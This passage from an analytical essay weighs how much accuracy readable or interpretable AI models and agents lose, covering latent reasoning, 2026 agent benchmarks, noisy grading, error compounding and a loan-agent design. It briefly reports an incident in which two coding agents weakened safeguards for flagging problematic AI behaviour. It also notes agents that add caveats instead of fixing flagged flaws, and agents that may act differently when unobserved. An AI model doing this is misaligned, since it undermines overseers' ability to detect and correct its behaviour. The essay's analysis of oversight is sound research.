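The clearer drawback of readable reasoning is that it takes longer. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly refines a fixed set of hidden vectors instead of producing them one after another. Its reasoning phase was substantially shorter than written reasoning, and also shorter than in models that produce their hidden vectors in sequence.

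Some evidence also suggests that making reasoning readable lowers accuracy. In *Latent Thought Flow*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that their latent model outperforms written chain-of-thought. However, their headline figures, a 9.5% gain in accuracy and 27.2% shorter reasoning, are average improvements over other latent models, so they don't measure the difference in accuracy between latent and readable reasoning.

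A compromise may recover much of the speed. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) trains a model to produce short thoughts while it is still processing the question, using natural language as training data so that the thoughts stay interpretable. The model was faster than written chain-of-thought on every task, but the paper reports that it was at least as accurate only on questions that combine several facts and on tasks that require tracking a changing situation.

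## What should we expect for agentic and open-ended tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as searching files, running programs and filling in web forms, and chooses each action based on earlier results. Nobody has built a fully interpretable agent that can do the work people now give to black-box agents, so any estimate of the loss in accuracy is an extrapolation from narrower tasks.

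### What agents do in late 2026

Agents change software, run experiments and use ordinary computer tools for hours at a time. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of some credentials.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's own agents finish research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may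 have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

Agents do worse when they have to decide what is worth doing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to graphics processors. The agents did all the engineering unaided. But the original authors graded the results as conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have lowered the scores. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

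Most properties of agentic and open-ended tasks predict that a fully readable model would lose a lot of accuracy. The inputs are raw text, code and images of screens, where the meaning of each piece depends on what surrounds it. The relationships also have many interacting parts. For example, whether an agent can safely delete a function depends on every file that uses it and on what those files do with the result. Pretraining on vast amounts of text also leaves a readable model little advantage in estimation error. Chess is similar, except that its inputs are tidy, and a neural network clearly beat the best chess formula experts could write.

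### How noisy are the outcomes?

Noise varies much more across agentic tasks than the other properties do. A mathematical proof checker gives the same result every time, and software tests nearly always do. Tests can miss a bug because they don't check for it, but that isn't noise. On such tasks, noise barely shrinks or hides an interpretable model's accuracy loss.

Judgements of research are far less consistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

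In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found even less agreement about research that nobody has done yet. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals from a language model. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement was 68% where they reported strong confidence, but only 49% over all judgements. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Agreement on these unusually clear cases is about 77%.

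The best language model chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, and the others performed within the range expected from guessing. Replacing most of these models with an interpretable rule that guessed at random would therefore have barely reduced accuracy. People did much better, so the outcome was at least partly predictable.

Some of the models' mistakes were also systematic. The best model was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

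In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Part of their evidence is the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-wrote. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides separate support in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's agents usually failed at writing code for serving models, even though people can test such code fairly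 objectively.

### How noisy grading hides a weaker system

Suppose a black-box agent writes a better research proposal than a readable agent in 70% of pairs. If a grader recognises the better proposal with probability a, then

black box's measured win rate = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a).

Wrong verdicts move the result towards 50%, as flipping labels at random would. We can't observe a directly, but if two graders both have accuracy a and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so we can estimate a from how often they agree. The table does this for the levels of agreement that Baig and colleagues found. The last column gives the number of pairs at which the black box's expected lead over 50% equals two standard errors.

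| Agreement between graders | Implied accuracy of each grader | Black box's measured win rate | Pairs needed to detect its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 70% | 21 |
| 77% | 87% | 65% | 42 |
| 68% | 80% | 62% | 65 |
| 53% | 62% | 55% | about 410 |

With 50 pairs and graders who agree 53% of the time, the black box's expected lead is five points, with a standard error of seven. A researcher would probably find no significant difference and might conclude that readability does not reduce quality. But the black box's proposal would still be better in 70% of pairs, so a company that chose the readable agent would get worse research.

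Graders can also share a bias, which raises their agreement without making them more accurate. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with human papers from 2026. In blinded expert reviews, the AI proposals trailed the human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. Graders who focused mainly on presentation would have underestimated the gap. Graders could make the same mistake with a readable agent whose main strength was clear writing.

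### Small differences over many steps

If a task requires all n of its steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. The next table compares a hypothetical black box that gets 99.9% of steps right with a readable system that gets 99.5% right.

| Steps | Black box | Readable system | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 |
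| 10 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 95.1% | 77.8% | 17.3 |
| 200 | 81.9% | 36.7% | 45.2 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 36.1 |

If a black box gets 99.9% of steps right and a readable system gets 99.5%, their chances of completing 200 steps without a mistake are about 82% and 37%. A test of 500 separate steps could easily miss this difference in accuracy, because the black box would make 0.5 mistakes on average and the readable system 2.5. A finding that two systems are equally accurate on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that they are equally accurate on long ones.

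### Why real tasks don't follow the formula

The steps of a real task are not independent. If OpenAI's agents failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. The October success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours would then imply about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents completed 35%.

Extrapolating over a longer range produces a larger error. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. According to figures in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on the company's own work. If their failure rate were constant, they would complete a three-hour task, which is 15 times as long, 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%,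 of the time. They actually complete 46% of tasks of about that length.

Agents probably find some tasks easy and others nearly impossible, whatever their length. Suppose an interpretable system gets 99.5% of steps right on average in 200-step tasks, and a single mistake fails the task. If mistakes are equally likely at every step of every task, the system completes 37% of the tasks. If it makes no mistakes on half of the tasks and gets 99% of steps right on the other half, it completes 57%. A constraint that caused occasional mistakes in every kind of task would therefore lower the completion rate more than one that caused the same number of mistakes in a few kinds of task.

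People or other programs can also check and repair readable steps. If they fix half of the readable system's errors before these do any harm, its success rate over 200 independent steps rises from 37% to 61%. Fixing 80% would raise it to 82%, the same as an unchecked black box. But a bank or software company would check the black box's work too. If checks fixed half of the black box's errors, its success rate would rise to 90%, and the readable system would need 90% of its errors fixed to match it. Readable steps therefore close the gap only if mistakes are much easier to find in them than in finished results.

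Mistakes may go unfixed even after they are found. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their papers to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that human graders later identified, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Some actions, such as paying out a loan, are also hard to undo. A check is useful only if the agent can't interfere with it. EconoTimes mentions an OpenAI incident report from October about two internal coding agents that weakened safeguards for flagging problematic AI behaviour.

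### What has to be readable?

Requiring an agent to be readable can mean that people must be able to read the whole model, its internal parts, or only the plans, code and reasoning it writes. The expected loss of accuracy is very different for each.

Making the whole model readable would probably reduce performance so much that the agent could no longer do the work. Besides the interactions, an agent needs an enormous amount of knowledge, such as how thousands of software libraries behave. Writing all of it as clear rules would produce something like an encyclopedia, where a person could look up any entry but could not read the whole computation. This prediction is an extrapolation, but weight-sparse transformers give it some support, since they need far more computing and people have so far deciphered only small parts of them.

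The main drawback of making a model's internal parts readable is that it takes more computing power, so a developer with a fixed budget would get a weaker agent. Researchers can instead describe parts of an ordinary network after training, which doesn't affect its performance, but their descriptions cover only some of what the network does.

Accuracy should fall least when we require only readable plans, code and reasoning, because the network that produces them can stay opaque. Training a model to write solutions that others could check still reduced its accuracy on school mathematics, and the loss could be larger on problems whose best solutions are hard to explain. In software, clarity might improve results over a long project, even if it slowed down the first version, because a clear program is easier for the next person or agent to change.

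The kind of interpretability to ask for depends on what someone needs to find out. A programmer who wants to know whether a program works can read and test it without knowing how the network produced it. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent would act differently when nobody was watching needs at least some access to the agent's internals, because its written plan may leave out what determined its choices.

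### A loan agent, part by part

For an agent that handles a bank's loan applications, how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose differs greatly between parts of the job, so the table below gives a separate estimate for each part. Only the estimate for default risk is based on direct measurements. The others are predictions based on the properties of each part.

| Part of the job | Main properties | Predicted accuracy cost of a readable model |
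|---|---|---|
| Reading payslips, bank statements and emails | Raw images and text, little noise | High |
| Spotting forged documents | Raw images, subtle combinations of clues, forgers who adapt | High |
| Estimating the risk of default | Meaningful columns, noisy outcome | Low |
| Applying the bank's lending rules | Exact inputs, rules already in writing | None |
| Writing to applicants | Open-ended text, noisy grading | High, but hard to measure |
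| Choosing the next step | A few standard routes and many exceptions | Low for routine cases, higher for unusual ones |

For default risk, the bank could use an EBM. On TabArena's home-equity credit and credit-card default datasets, the EBM was almost as accurate as the best black box of 2025, though foundation models may have widened the gap since.

Using a readable model to extract facts from the documents could do much more harm. Suppose the agent has to extract 20 facts from each application, such as income and existing debts. A network gets each fact right 99.9% of the time, and hand-written rules get each one right 99.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, the network gets all 20 facts right in 98% of applications and the rules in only 90%. These rates are invented, but they show how the bank could lose more through errors in the inputs than through its choice of risk model.

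The bank could therefore let a network read the documents and record each fact in a form, then use an EBM and written rules for the decision. An employee could check an entry such as "monthly income: $4,200" against the payslip. The form resembles a concept bottleneck, but a plain figure leaves less room for leakage than a concept score. The bank could follow the whole calculation from the form to the decision, but the network could still misread a payslip or miss a forgery for reasons nobody can see.

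In unusual cases, a language model would have to write the letters to applicants and decide what to do next. The bank could then ask the model for a written plan and keep a record of every action. It could also require an employee's approval before the model rejects an applicant or pays out money, since mistakes in those actions are the hardest to repair.

### The case against using tabular evidence at all

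Results about tables may not apply to agents. An analyst fits a new model to each table to predict one outcome column, whereas an agent has to handle thousands of kinds of task with the same weights, including tasks that nobody anticipated. The trade-off between estimation error and approximation error also assumes a fixed source of data, but an agent's actions change what it sees next. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file may spend the next hour on the wrong problem.

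The accuracy cost is also hard to define for most agentic tasks, because no interpretable model can attempt them. A program written by a language model might count as readable, but it is usually something the black-box model produces while doing the task, not a replacement for that model.

Herre and colleagues found that dataset statistics were poor predictors of results even from one tabular dataset to another, so we should have little confidence in predictions that extrapolate from tabular data to agents.

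This objection is strong against any numerical forecast and against the hope that small losses on tabular data imply small losses for agents. It is weaker against the arithmetic of noisy grading, which applies to any comparison of two systems. It is also weaker against the prediction that a fully readable agent would perform much worse, because that prediction relies mainly on evidence from image classifiers, language models and chess engines. The loan agent's risk model is a tabular model, so the tabular evidence applies to it directly.

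The most uncertain prediction is that readable plans and reasoning reduce accuracy only slightly on long tasks. To test it, researchers could give two versions of the same agent the same software tasks, require only one version to write steps that a weaker model can check, and grade the results with automatic tests. Running both versions on tasks of 10, 50 and 200 steps, with and without repairs, would show whether the accuracy gap grows with length, as the formula predicts, and how much checking narrows it.
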